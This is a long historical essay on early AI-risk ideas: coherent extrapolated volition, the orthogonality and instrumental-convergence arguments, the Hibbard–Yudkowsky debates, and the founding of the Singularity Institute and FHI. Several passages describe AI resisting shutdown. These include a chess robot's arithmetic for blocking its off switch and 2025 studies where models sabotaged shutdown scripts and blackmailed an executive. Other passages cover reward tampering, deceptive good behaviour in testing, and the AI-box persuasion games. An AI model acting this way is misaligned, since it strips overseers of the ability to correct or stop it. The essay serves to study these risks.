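Yudkowsky wanted to start from everyone alive and let their extrapolated volition decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. He saw the programmers as ordinary people who deserved no extra votes. To test whether the programmers were being fair, he imagined al-Qaeda members building an AI and asked what he would advise them to do. He would not want them to write their own morality into it, so he concluded that he should not write in his own. They in turn would advise him to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims.

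This is a good argument against letting programmers choose the outcome, but it does not settle whom to include. Chimpanzees, for example, have no say in whether they are included. Yudkowsky admitted that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". His imaginary terrorists also want to extrapolate people far enough for everyone to accept Islam, which shows that how far to extrapolate could be as contentious as whom to include.

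Christian Rovner, who questioned Yudkowsky about the essay, worried that a majority could coerce everyone else. Yudkowsky agreed that it could. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to allow the torture of new minds that had no vote. Still, he refused to write in a bill of rights. He thought an AI could learn what rights people have only by asking people, and he expected that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

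Rovner preferred to let each person's volition govern only that person. Yudkowsky replied that a collective process could choose this arrangement later, while separate individuals could not undo a mistake in the rules that separated them. He also asked what would happen to babies, who currently have no wish to become adults. His first reply is weaker than it looks, because a majority that excludes a minority may also be taking a step that the minority cannot undo.

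Yudkowsky's remaining protection was a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would see the predicted result and could only approve or reject it. The programmers could also refuse to go ahead, but they should not adjust the result to suit themselves. If the first version failed, he would allow them perhaps three tries in all. He knew that even a wise judge might reject something good, since an American from 1800 would have found much of the America of 2000 horrifying.

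### Is there one answer?

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal, that people's wishes might never converge and that it would be difficult to carry out. On the first, Yudkowsky expected much disagreement to come from false beliefs and from feelings people would rather not have. He also thought kind wishes add up while hostile ones cancel out. For example, if Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, their wishes conflict, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King each loved everyone, so their wishes agree.

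These examples show only how agreement could arise. People who know the same facts and bear no ill will may still disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might have no coherent set of wishes, and insisted that the AI must not force an answer in that case.

Even one person may not have a single extrapolated volition. Someone who learns about physics before religion may end up with different values than if they had learned about religion first. Yudkowsky allowed the AI to try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement. He also conceded that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final systems, each best by its own standard. He was content with this as long as people ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". But if several answers are possible, the programmers' choice of definition helps to select one,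 which gives them some of the influence he wanted them to avoid.

Yudkowsky also had to avoid circular reasoning. An AI cannot find out what wisdom is by asking what people would say if they were wiser, because it would need to know what wisdom is to make them wiser. He proposed starting with changes that do not require a definition of wisdom, such as giving people more knowledge and more time to think, and then asking the improved people what wisdom is. This helps only if the AI can tell which changes are improvements. New facts are a fairly safe start, but choosing which arguments people hear, and in what order, can also shape their values.

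### Can anyone compute it?

Yudkowsky considered the task far beyond hopeless for an ordinary program. He wanted a generally intelligent AI to learn how to do it, using detailed models of individual people and how they influence one another. The AI would not have to predict each life exactly. It might, for example, be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposal, and this could be enough to act on.

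This answer is more plausible for handling an emergency than for deciding the whole future. An AI may be able to predict that nearly everyone would want a deadly epidemic stopped, even if it doesn't know what each person will value in fifty years. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would mostly provide such emergency help and leave people to work out the rest themselves. But the AI would have to be extremely capable before it could discover its full instructions, so the programmers would need another way to make it safe until then.

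A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be conscious, so the AI could harm simulated people while working out what real people wanted. Yudkowsky proposed forbidding conscious simulations and accepting less accurate predictions. He saw that this might bias the result or prevent the extrapolation from starting, especially on the question of which simulations are conscious. He had no solution and told readers to ask him again in a year.

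### His later verdicts

In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not got the theory right in 2001, "not even close". He still thought that looking for a goal people could correct had been the right approach, and he saw the beginnings of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in it.

Two days after writing his essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky called it "already obsolete" because he had confused a process for deciding what future people want with a description of a future they might like. The rules for weighing strong and weak wishes were mainly part of that description. If the AI began with a rule that required compromise, people might have to compromise even on whether to abandon the rule. He left the original text in place and added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

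The LessWrong Wiki repeats the word "obsolete", but Yudkowsky is milder in his own note at the start of the essay, where he describes the text as not "too far from the mark". The central idea also remained in use despite his doubts. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) presented it to machine ethics researchers as an alternative to programming any particular moral theory into an AI.

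## Why an AI was expected to be unfriendly by default

Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* for programmers who wanted to know how to give an AI good goals. Over the next seven years, he and others turned to what would happen if programmers failed or never tried. By 2008 they were arguing that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would be dangerous unless its makers had taken specific and difficult steps to prevent it. They called a powerful AI unfriendly if its goals were not good for people, even if it was not hostile.

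Early writers on AI risk argued that an intelligent machine can have any goal, that most goals lead to the same dangerous means, and that people cannot correct a machine once it is stronger than they are. The first two claims later became known as the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky used both in a list of statements that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. Caplan (2016) agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to judge.

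### Intelligence without human goals

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and warned against imagining it as a very clever person. Humans are rarely willing slaves, but he thought a superintelligence could plausibly want only to serve humanity and have no desire to free itself. It could just as well have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Later in the paper, he described such a machine turning first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, which he thought could happen if a well-meaning team made a big mistake in designing its goal system.

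Like Yudkowsky in 2001, Bostrom thought a machine would keep such a goal, because giving it up would make the goal less likely to be achieved. He applied this argument only to minds with a clearly identified top goal, and doubted that humans have one. He advised builders to give a superintelligence a clear top goal so that its friendliness would last, but the same design would also preserve a mistake in that goal.

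The paperclip example shows only that a bad goal is possible, and nobody is trying to build a paperclip machine. Bostrom did not claim that disaster was the normal result. Like Yudkowsky in 1999, he wanted a superintelligence as protection against nanotechnology, and he recommended building one "with great care, as soon as possible". An AI would be dangerous by default only if goals that look harmless were dangerous too.

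### The same means for most goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He predicted that without very careful design it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

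The argument assumes only that the system picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system works inside. Omohundro derived the drives one by one.

**Self-improvement.** If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better chess for the rest of its existence, so a good change to its code is worth more than almost anything else it can do. A bad change could do damage for just as long, so the robot has reason to study itself first. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-modification, because a robot that cannot edit its own code might build another machine to run the improved version.

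**Rationality.** A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel between them and never be better off. According to a theorem in economics, a system avoids all such losses only if it acts as though it assigned every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. Competitors exploit only the inconsistencies they have noticed, but a machine that examines its own design can also remove the others, if doing so takes few enough resources. Consistency alone does not make a machine dangerous, since a machine could consistently want to obey people.

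**Protecting its goals.** A machine that loves books will not want to become one that burns them, for the reason Bostrom gave. Omohundro added three exceptions, in which a machine might change its own goals. It might have the goal that its stored goal should be zero. It might delete part of its goals to save memory. Or, in a case he credited to Carl Shulman, it might add a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking.

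Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised the argument mathematically and found that whether it holds depends on how the machine evaluates the future. A machine will keep its present goals if it judges future events by them and foresees how a change of goals would affect its behaviour. If it instead judges future events by the goals it will have at the time, it can do better by switching to a goal that is easier to satisfy, so the chess robot might decide to value sitting still.

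**Protecting its measure of success.** A chess robot might have a register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and raise the number directly, like a rat that presses a lever wired to its pleasure centre. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. This is easy for chess but much harder for a goal such as human happiness, which a machine can observe only indirectly.

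A chess-playing robot has a reason to resist being switched off even if it does not fear death, because it cannot play chess once it is off. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot plays 20 games a day and could run for another 1,000 days, but its owner plans to switch it off tonight. If it gives up a day's play to try to block the switch, with a 10% chance of success, it gains an average of 0.10 × 20,000 − 20 = 1,980 games.

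The owner could counteract this by setting a penalty equivalent to 5,000 games for any such attempt. The robot then leaves the switch alone. But if it later becomes clever enough to have a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth 10,000 − 20 − 5,000 = 4,980 games, so the penalty no longer deters it.

**Resources.** Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and a machine whose only goal is to win at chess has no reason to avoid hurting people to get them. But the argument that a drive shared by most machines would make most of them dangerous is weakest here. A machine could buy resources instead of stealing them, and stealing is a poor plan if people can catch the machine and switch it off. The drive is therefore dangerous mainly in a machine that expects to defeat any attempt to stop it.

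Existing chess programs have none of these drives. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that such a program's goals mean nothing outside the space of moves it searches. The program cannot plan to protect its power supply because it represents only a board and pieces. The objection applies to ordinary chess programs but not to the robot Omohundro described, which can model its own future and act outside the game. Whether a machine would have these drives depends on how much of the world it can represent and affect, and a narrow goal does not limit that.

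### Mistakes that nobody can correct

This would be less alarming if people could always repair a machine after it misbehaved. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković), Yudkowsky (2008) argued that they can do so only for a while. While programmers are cleverer than their AI, they can change its code whether or not it agrees. Once it is cleverer, it may resist the change and will probably win. Its goal system must work by then, but the programmers can test it only earlier, when the AI is much less capable.

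He illustrated the difficulty with a story about the US Army that he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of the photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, it did no better than chance. All the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. The researchers had properly tested it on photographs left out of the training set, but those photographs had the same flaw.

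Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which an AI does not do what its makers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which it works as intended but its makers were wrong to want the result. His example of philosophical failure was a programmer who builds an AI to bring in communism because he believes it will make people happy. If the AI valued happiness, it could discover that the programmer's belief was false and change course, but if it valued communism itself, that discovery would give it no reason to stop pursuing communism.

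The change from a weak AI to a strong one could also be sudden. In 1998 Yudkowsky had described a threshold for self-sustaining growth, which he now compared to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942 when Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of uranium and graphite. A reactor's behaviour depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. Similarly, if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9994 others, the chain dies out after about 1 / (1 − 0.9994), or 1,667, improvements. If it leads to 1.0006, the chain can grow without limit. A tiny difference in the AI's ability to improve itself could therefore determine whether its makers have time to study it or it outpaces them. Yudkowsky still had no measurement of where an AI would reach the threshold.

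Finally, the AI must be powerful enough for its mistakes to matter. Yudkowsky still expected nanotechnology to give a superintelligence that power. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, but it can use your atoms for something else. He also warned against predicting what an AI will do from its power alone. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but the future will be full of cheesecake only if someone also wants to bake them. The warning also applies to pessimists, who have to show that an AI would have a reason to take people apart. The chapter therefore depends on the arguments about goals and means.

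### Hibbard's happy faces

The chapter's example of a technical failure came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In a 2001 article, "Super-intelligent machines", he rejected laws like Asimov's because he thought their ambiguities could not be resolved, and wanted machines to love people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned permanently into more intelligent ones, as the basis for rewarding or punishing everything they do.

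Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, if powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. When Yudkowsky circulated a draft in 2006, Hibbard complained in *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) that he had never proposed the army's kind of neural network. He argued that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any person and would not be fooled by a smiley. He had also changed the design in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is from whether people agreed with it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

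Yudkowsky (2006), in his own *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that nobody gives the AI its code to look over and hand back if it does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." He agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. Any computer can see that two pictures differ. The question was whether it would put both in the category that earns a reward, and Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) sets this out with two collections of examples. In simplified form:

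| Example | When the AI meets it | Label people want | Another rule that fits the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | In training | Yes | Yes |
| Frowns, cats, a boat | In training | No | No |
| A new human smile | Later | Yes | Yes |
| Tiny molecular smiley | Later | No | Yes |
| A galaxy | Later | No | No |

Both rules give the right answer on every example in the training set, so the AI cannot tell from that set which one its makers meant. Usually, far more than two rules fit the examples. A black-and-white picture two pixels wide and two high can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort these into smiles and non-smiles. After a teacher has labelled ten of the pictures, 2⁶ = 64 ways still fit. With more computing power, a learner must still choose among them, and its choice depends on its inductive bias, the kinds of rule it favours before it sees any data.

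In the later *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize". But he thought a machine could learn to do this, since people constantly rely on one another to classify things in roughly the same way, and all agree that a molecular smiley is not a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn human categories if it is rewarded for agreeing with people about them.

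Hibbard was right that a clever machine can learn human categories from examples. Current language models, trained on human writing and then on people's judgements, can explain that filling the galaxy with smiley faces would not make anyone happy. Yudkowsky made this kind of learning sound less feasible than it turned out to be. He mocked the idea of a chess player based on a neural network trained on examples of winning and losing. But Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now judges positions with a neural network, though it still searches through moves.

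But Yudkowsky was right that Hibbard had found no contradiction. A machine may know exactly what people mean by happiness and still be rewarded for something else, just as a salesman on commission may know that a customer does not need a car and still try to sell it. The 2001 design would fail even if the machine recognised smiles perfectly, because a smile is only a sign of happiness. Yudkowsky pointed out that a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. He thought the 2004 version would fail in a similar way, with the AI mass-producing things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

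Hibbard no longer defended the permanent version, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. By 2006 he had added other conditions. The machine should count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it would not kill the unhappy ones. It should also give unhappiness extra weight, and average happiness over people so that it would not simply breed more of them. Each condition blocks a bad plan that Hibbard had thought of, but he could not be sure he had thought of them all. Wiener's programmers faced the same difficulty when they wrote the rules of a war game. Hibbard admitted that he could offer no proof that such an AI would stay friendly, only a better chance.

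A reader of *Magical Categories* gave a further reason to doubt that testing is reliable. A machine that wants smiles could get a few now by pleasing its programmers, or vastly more later by manufacturing them. It would therefore behave well at first mainly to stop the programmers from changing it. The argument applies only to a machine that plans far ahead and understands its situation, but programmers could learn very little about what such a machine wants from its good behaviour in the laboratory.

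### Who would choose the values?

Hibbard also had a political objection. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the most dangerous AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not on researchers' desktops. Corporations would give these machines the goal of profit, and governments would give them political and military power. The Singularity Institute's guidelines left words such as "valid" and "good" for programmers or the AI to define, so the owners could define them as they liked. He concluded that only a strong public movement could force the owners to protect everyone, through regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

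In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) replied that few people want to destroy the world, and "The problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that anyone who tried to build an AI to serve only himself would fail, because he would not understand AI well enough to give it any goal reliably. People who fought over the AI's values would therefore only be fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He added that anyone who did understand AI well enough could give it values that were fair to the whole species.

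Yudkowsky was right that people cannot misuse a machine that does not do what they intend. But the last step of his argument confuses what people can do with what they will do, since someone who knows how to give an AI any values can choose selfish ones. Against this, he offered only his belief that no one capable of mastering the subject would use it for something "so small and mean". Samuel had also relied on the maker's understanding, though to keep the machine under control.

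He also listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's proposals. Two of them describe the years since fairly well. More computing power has generally brought more capable AI, and several companies have advanced at a similar pace, with no single AI suddenly leaving the rest behind. Another, that government inspectors could judge a system's morality from its design, has proved wrong so far, because neither inspectors nor the system's makers can do this.

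Later that month Yudkowsky asked for one regulation, described in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity (quoted in Hibbard's reply of 29 May 2003). Hibbard answered that his argument rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and he drafted a rule at the institute's request. According to Hibbard's message of 30 May 2003, Yudkowsky said that democracy "has known bugs" and called Hibbard's use of reinforcement learning "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

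In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006), Hibbard asked what the institute would do if governments were not to enforce a friendly design. Did it mean to build AI first and take over the world before anyone else could react? If not, how would it make others use the design? A correct theory of Friendly AI protects people only if the first powerful AI is built on it, and the theory cannot ensure that. In a later conversation with Luke Muehlhauser of the institute, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard wrote that he worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that knew the values of its rich and powerful masters and dominated everyone else on their behalf.

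### Pinker and Goertzel

In a 2015 answer to the website Edge's annual question, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that predictions of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that being intelligent is different from having desires, and that humans seek dominance because natural selection made them competitive, a trait engineers have no need to build into a machine.

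That last sentence is close to Bostrom's view, and Yudkowsky had spent many pages of *Creating Friendly AI* arguing against reading human motives into machines. Pinker's objection works against stories in which robots resent their masters, but not against Omohundro's robot, which resists being switched off only because staying on lets it play more chess. Omohundro did invite the misunderstanding by using the word "drives" and comparing the robot to a human sociopath.

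Pinker's other objection addresses the argument more directly. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he asked why people clever enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He also doubted that an AI able to rearrange matter would make elementary mistakes about what people meant. Hibbard had raised the second doubt too, and the answer is that an AI could know what people mean without wanting to do it. The first is harder to dismiss, because engineers do test dangerous products and can increase a machine's powers a little at a time. Yudkowsky would reply that they cannot safely test the final step, though the seriousness of that problem depends on how large the step is.

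Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher trying to build general intelligence, thought the Hibbard dispute, too, was mainly about how quickly AI would advance. In a message of 23 May 2003, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Goertzel divided the participants into those who expected a hard takeoff, driven by a radical insight and a system's rapid self-improvement, and those who expected a soft one, in which people approach true AI gradually. In a soft takeoff, mistakes appear while they are still small, and governments have time to respond.

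Goertzel made a fuller case in a 2010 blog post, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The "scary idea" was that anyone who built advanced AI without a special theory of Friendliness would very probably end the human race. Goertzel took the risk seriously but said nobody had written out a convincing argument that it was so high. He argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds might well be indifferent to people, but that developers would design an AI with people in mind and teach it among them. They would also learn more about its ethics from early systems than from theory alone.

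This is a fair reply to arguments that only count possible goals. Few of the possible arrangements of bricks are houses, but builders reliably produce houses. The comparison helps Goertzel only if developers can see what they have built, as a builder can see a missing wall, and the people in Yudkowsky's tank story could not. Goertzel showed that one cannot justify a claim about "almost any AI" without knowing how AIs will be made, but he did not show that teaching would work.

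### Shutdown tests in present models

Developers now make AI systems by training neural networks on human writing and then rewarding the answers and actions they want. In 2025 researchers began to test whether these systems protect themselves, as Omohundro predicted. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave language models simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that a script would shut the computer down if it asked for the next problem. The model could edit files, including the script.

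In an early round of the test, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100. Across later versions of the test, which included newer models, the highest rate was 97%. The rates varied greatly with the wording of the instructions.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* they told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. This counts against the idea that the models had a strong wish to survive. It counts less against Omohundro's argument, because his robot resists only to finish its task and he allowed that designers could counteract the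 drive. One clear sentence was enough to stop the resistance here, but a penalty on his chess robot might stop working as the robot became more capable.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, and reported no case of such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test.

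The models in both studies sometimes acted to stay switched on although nobody had given them that goal. Neither study can show how much of this behaviour came from reasoning, as it would in Omohundro's robot, and how much came from imitating the people and fictional machines in their training data. The human psychology Pinker wrote about may therefore have entered the models after all, through that data.

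## The first organisations founded on the concern

Whether the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, was the first AI-risk organisation depends on whether one judges it by its founding aim or by the work it came to do. MIRI describes itself as the first to work on aligning superintelligent AI, or giving it goals that are good for people, as a technical problem. It published *Creating Friendly AI* within a year of its founding, which supports this claim. But its founders had set out to build a superintelligence quickly, and protecting people from one became the main purpose only later.

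### An institute to build a superintelligence

In September 1999, ten days before he turned twenty, Yudkowsky asked a mailing list who had founded the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, where their first money came from and what their charters said (*History of ExI and Foresight?*, 1999). He was sure his readers could guess why he was asking.

The plan he published on New Year's Day 2000 included guesses at what an institute could do with different amounts of money:

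| Funding | What the institute could do |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Obtain nonprofit status and look for a donor |
| $100,000 to $1 million | Pay at least two full-time developers |
| About $10 million | Employ development teams and writers, and hold conventions |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Reach the Singularity, perhaps before a war fought with nanotechnology |

Yudkowsky warned that even the order of magnitude might be wrong. He used the Foresight Institute as a comparison, which spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff in 1999. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money, since even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their funds from a few large donors.

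The first donors were Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur whom Yudkowsky had met on the Extropians' mailing list, and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. In late July 2000 they and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta with the Atkinses' money. When the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More asked that September whether its purpose was to research the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system", Yudkowsky replied that it was neither: "We're here to build the superintelligence."

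By then he had dropped the idea of an open-source project supported by a whole new industry. He thought he now understood seed AI better, and that a small private team might be able to build it. The institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001. In its announcement, which survives as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, it said it was beginning to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects. Its long-term purpose was still to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level.

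Some transhumanists already doubted that hastening the Singularity was good. In an exchange that Atkins quoted in the autumn of 2000, one person calculated that if the Extropy Institute brought the Singularity four days closer, it would save six lives for every ten dollars it spent. The calculation assumed that a superintelligence would end death, so bringing it closer would save everyone who would otherwise have died in those four days. A list member named Samantha answered that it was "not at all clear" that the Singularity would save lives rather than destroy them. If rushing the Singularity makes it more likely to kill everyone, a donation that brings it closer may cause more deaths than it prevents.

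### From haste to caution

The institute's stated aims, most of which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects from its tax forms and website, changed gradually:

| Period | Stated aim |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | "Build the superintelligence" |
| 2000 to 2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| From 2007 | Develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" general AI |
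| From 2010 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community, and improve humanity's chances of survival |
| From 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one only "as necessary" |

The word "Friendly" on the form for 2000 is weak evidence of what the founders thought that July, because charities fill in these forms after the year has ended. However, Yudkowsky later wrote that at twenty, between September 1999 and September 2000, he had acknowledged the flaw in his trust that a superintelligence would find out what was right. If so, he gave up that belief at about the time he founded an institute to build a superintelligence.

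Yudkowsky concluded that its makers had to get its goals right, not that nobody should build it, and he thought the institute was the group most likely to try. He later declared on his website that everything he had written in 2002 or earlier was completely obsolete, which dates his final break with his old outlook to about the end of 2002.

The institute therefore changed course in two stages. By the spring of 2001 it had made safety a condition of the project, though it still wanted to finish first. Over the following decade, it shifted from building an AI to prevention and theory. KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) described the institute's purpose as making AI more likely to benefit everyone, and did not mention building anything. However, the last clause of its 2013 mission still allowed for building an AI.

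### Money, staff and readers

After two years, the institute nearly lost the funding for its only researcher's salary. In November 2002 Brian Atkins announced that he and Sabine could no longer support it, because of "a long series of personal financial issues". Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, passed on the news and looked for new backers. The institute had also started a programming language, Flare, in 2001 as a tool for building AI, but that project ended in 2003.

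Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004 and gave the institute a more conventional public image. That May, in the bulletin *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) called it "a nonprofit and community for humane AI research". The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and the following winter the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000. In the winter of 2010, Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000. Yudkowsky's forecast about large donors proved right, although the sums were closer to the second row of his table than the fourth.

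The institute was small, and its financial controls were weak. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than Thiel's matching offer. The institute recovered part of the money through legal action and made her its chief compliance officer.

Most of the institute's early supporters met on SL4, a mailing list that opened in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky used to measure how much future technology a person could comfortably contemplate. He advised writers not to push readers up more than two levels at once, so the list was for people who did not need a gradual introduction.

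In 2002 Yudkowsky used volunteers to test whether people could keep a dangerous AI confined, a question on which Vinge and Drexler had disagreed. He played an AI confined to a computer and typed messages to a "gatekeeper", who only had to keep refusing to let him out. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, David McFadzean in July, and Carl Shulman in 2005. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had lost two more games. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could judge what had persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work when the stakes were real. But even one success is enough to disprove the claim that no one could ever be persuaded to let the AI out.

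The Singularity Summits reached a much larger audience. The first, a one-day meeting at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, brought together scientists, entrepreneurs and futurists, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* called it a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. The institute held one every year until 2012. The summits attracted people who wanted faster progress as well as people who feared it, and they publicised the institute more reliably than its warning.

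Blogs were a better way to find people who would work on the problem. As early as April 2003, Yudkowsky had told SL4 that the institute needed bright programmers and that he planned to attract them with a book on rationality. After the economist Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, Yudkowsky wrote much of the material for the book there as a long series of essays. At the end of 2008, he and Hanson debated on the blog whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which Hanson doubted. Yudkowsky opened his own site, LessWrong, in February 2009, and many of the institute's visiting fellows first heard of the institute there. His serial novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began in 2010, was the first contact for at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013.

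Recruits who had learned how to reason from Yudkowsky's essays were likely to find his arguments about AI convincing, so their agreement was not much of an independent check on those arguments.

People at the institute did not yet all agree, however. Ben Goertzel, who attacked the institute's "scary idea" in 2010, had been its director of research since 2007. In 2008 it helped him found OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, and 11 interns worked on it that summer with money from Google. Yudkowsky's institute was therefore supporting an attempt to build general AI without a theory of Friendliness in the same year that he published his chapter on how a powerful AI could kill everyone by mistake.

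### Existential risk and the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom approached the subject from philosophy. In "Existential Risks" (2002) he defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition has two branches, and the second makes it much wider than extinction. He sorted the disasters into four classes:

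- **Bangs** destroy intelligent life suddenly, by accident or on purpose.
- **Crunches** leave people alive but end their chance of becoming posthuman, which means going far beyond present human abilities.
- **Shrieks** allow some form of posthuman life, but only a narrow and undesirable one.
- **Whimpers** let posthuman life develop and then lose what made it valuable.

Bostrom's 2002 list of disasters was long, and within each class he put those he thought most likely first. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth among the bangs, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people might unknowingly be living. A flawed superintelligence also appeared lower than first among the shrieks, because a machine could keep people alive but lock them into a bad future.

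The definition gave very different threats a common measure. Bostrom's proposed rule for choosing between them was to maximise the chance of any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The world wars hardly count by this measure because humanity recovered from them, and he called even the worst such catastrophes "mere ripples" from the viewpoint of humankind as a whole. The mass unemployment Wiener warned of would not count either.

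The second branch depends on a view of what humanity's potential is. If people lived in peace and comfort for a million years but never became posthuman, this would be a crunch under Bostrom's scheme, on the same list as extinction, but someone who does not share his transhumanism might call it a success. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the related argument in 2021 that a "techno-utopian approach" had dominated the field and that its definitions carried those values. The objection matters less for the first branch, because people who are not transhumanists also object to everyone dying. The second branch also explains why people who feared AI so much seldom proposed giving it up for good, since permanently renouncing the technology could itself be a disaster under this definition.

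In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and to a new school that the computing entrepreneur James Martin had endowed for research on the century's problems. Foundations and private donors later gave it grants. The largest, about £13 million, came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, in 2018.

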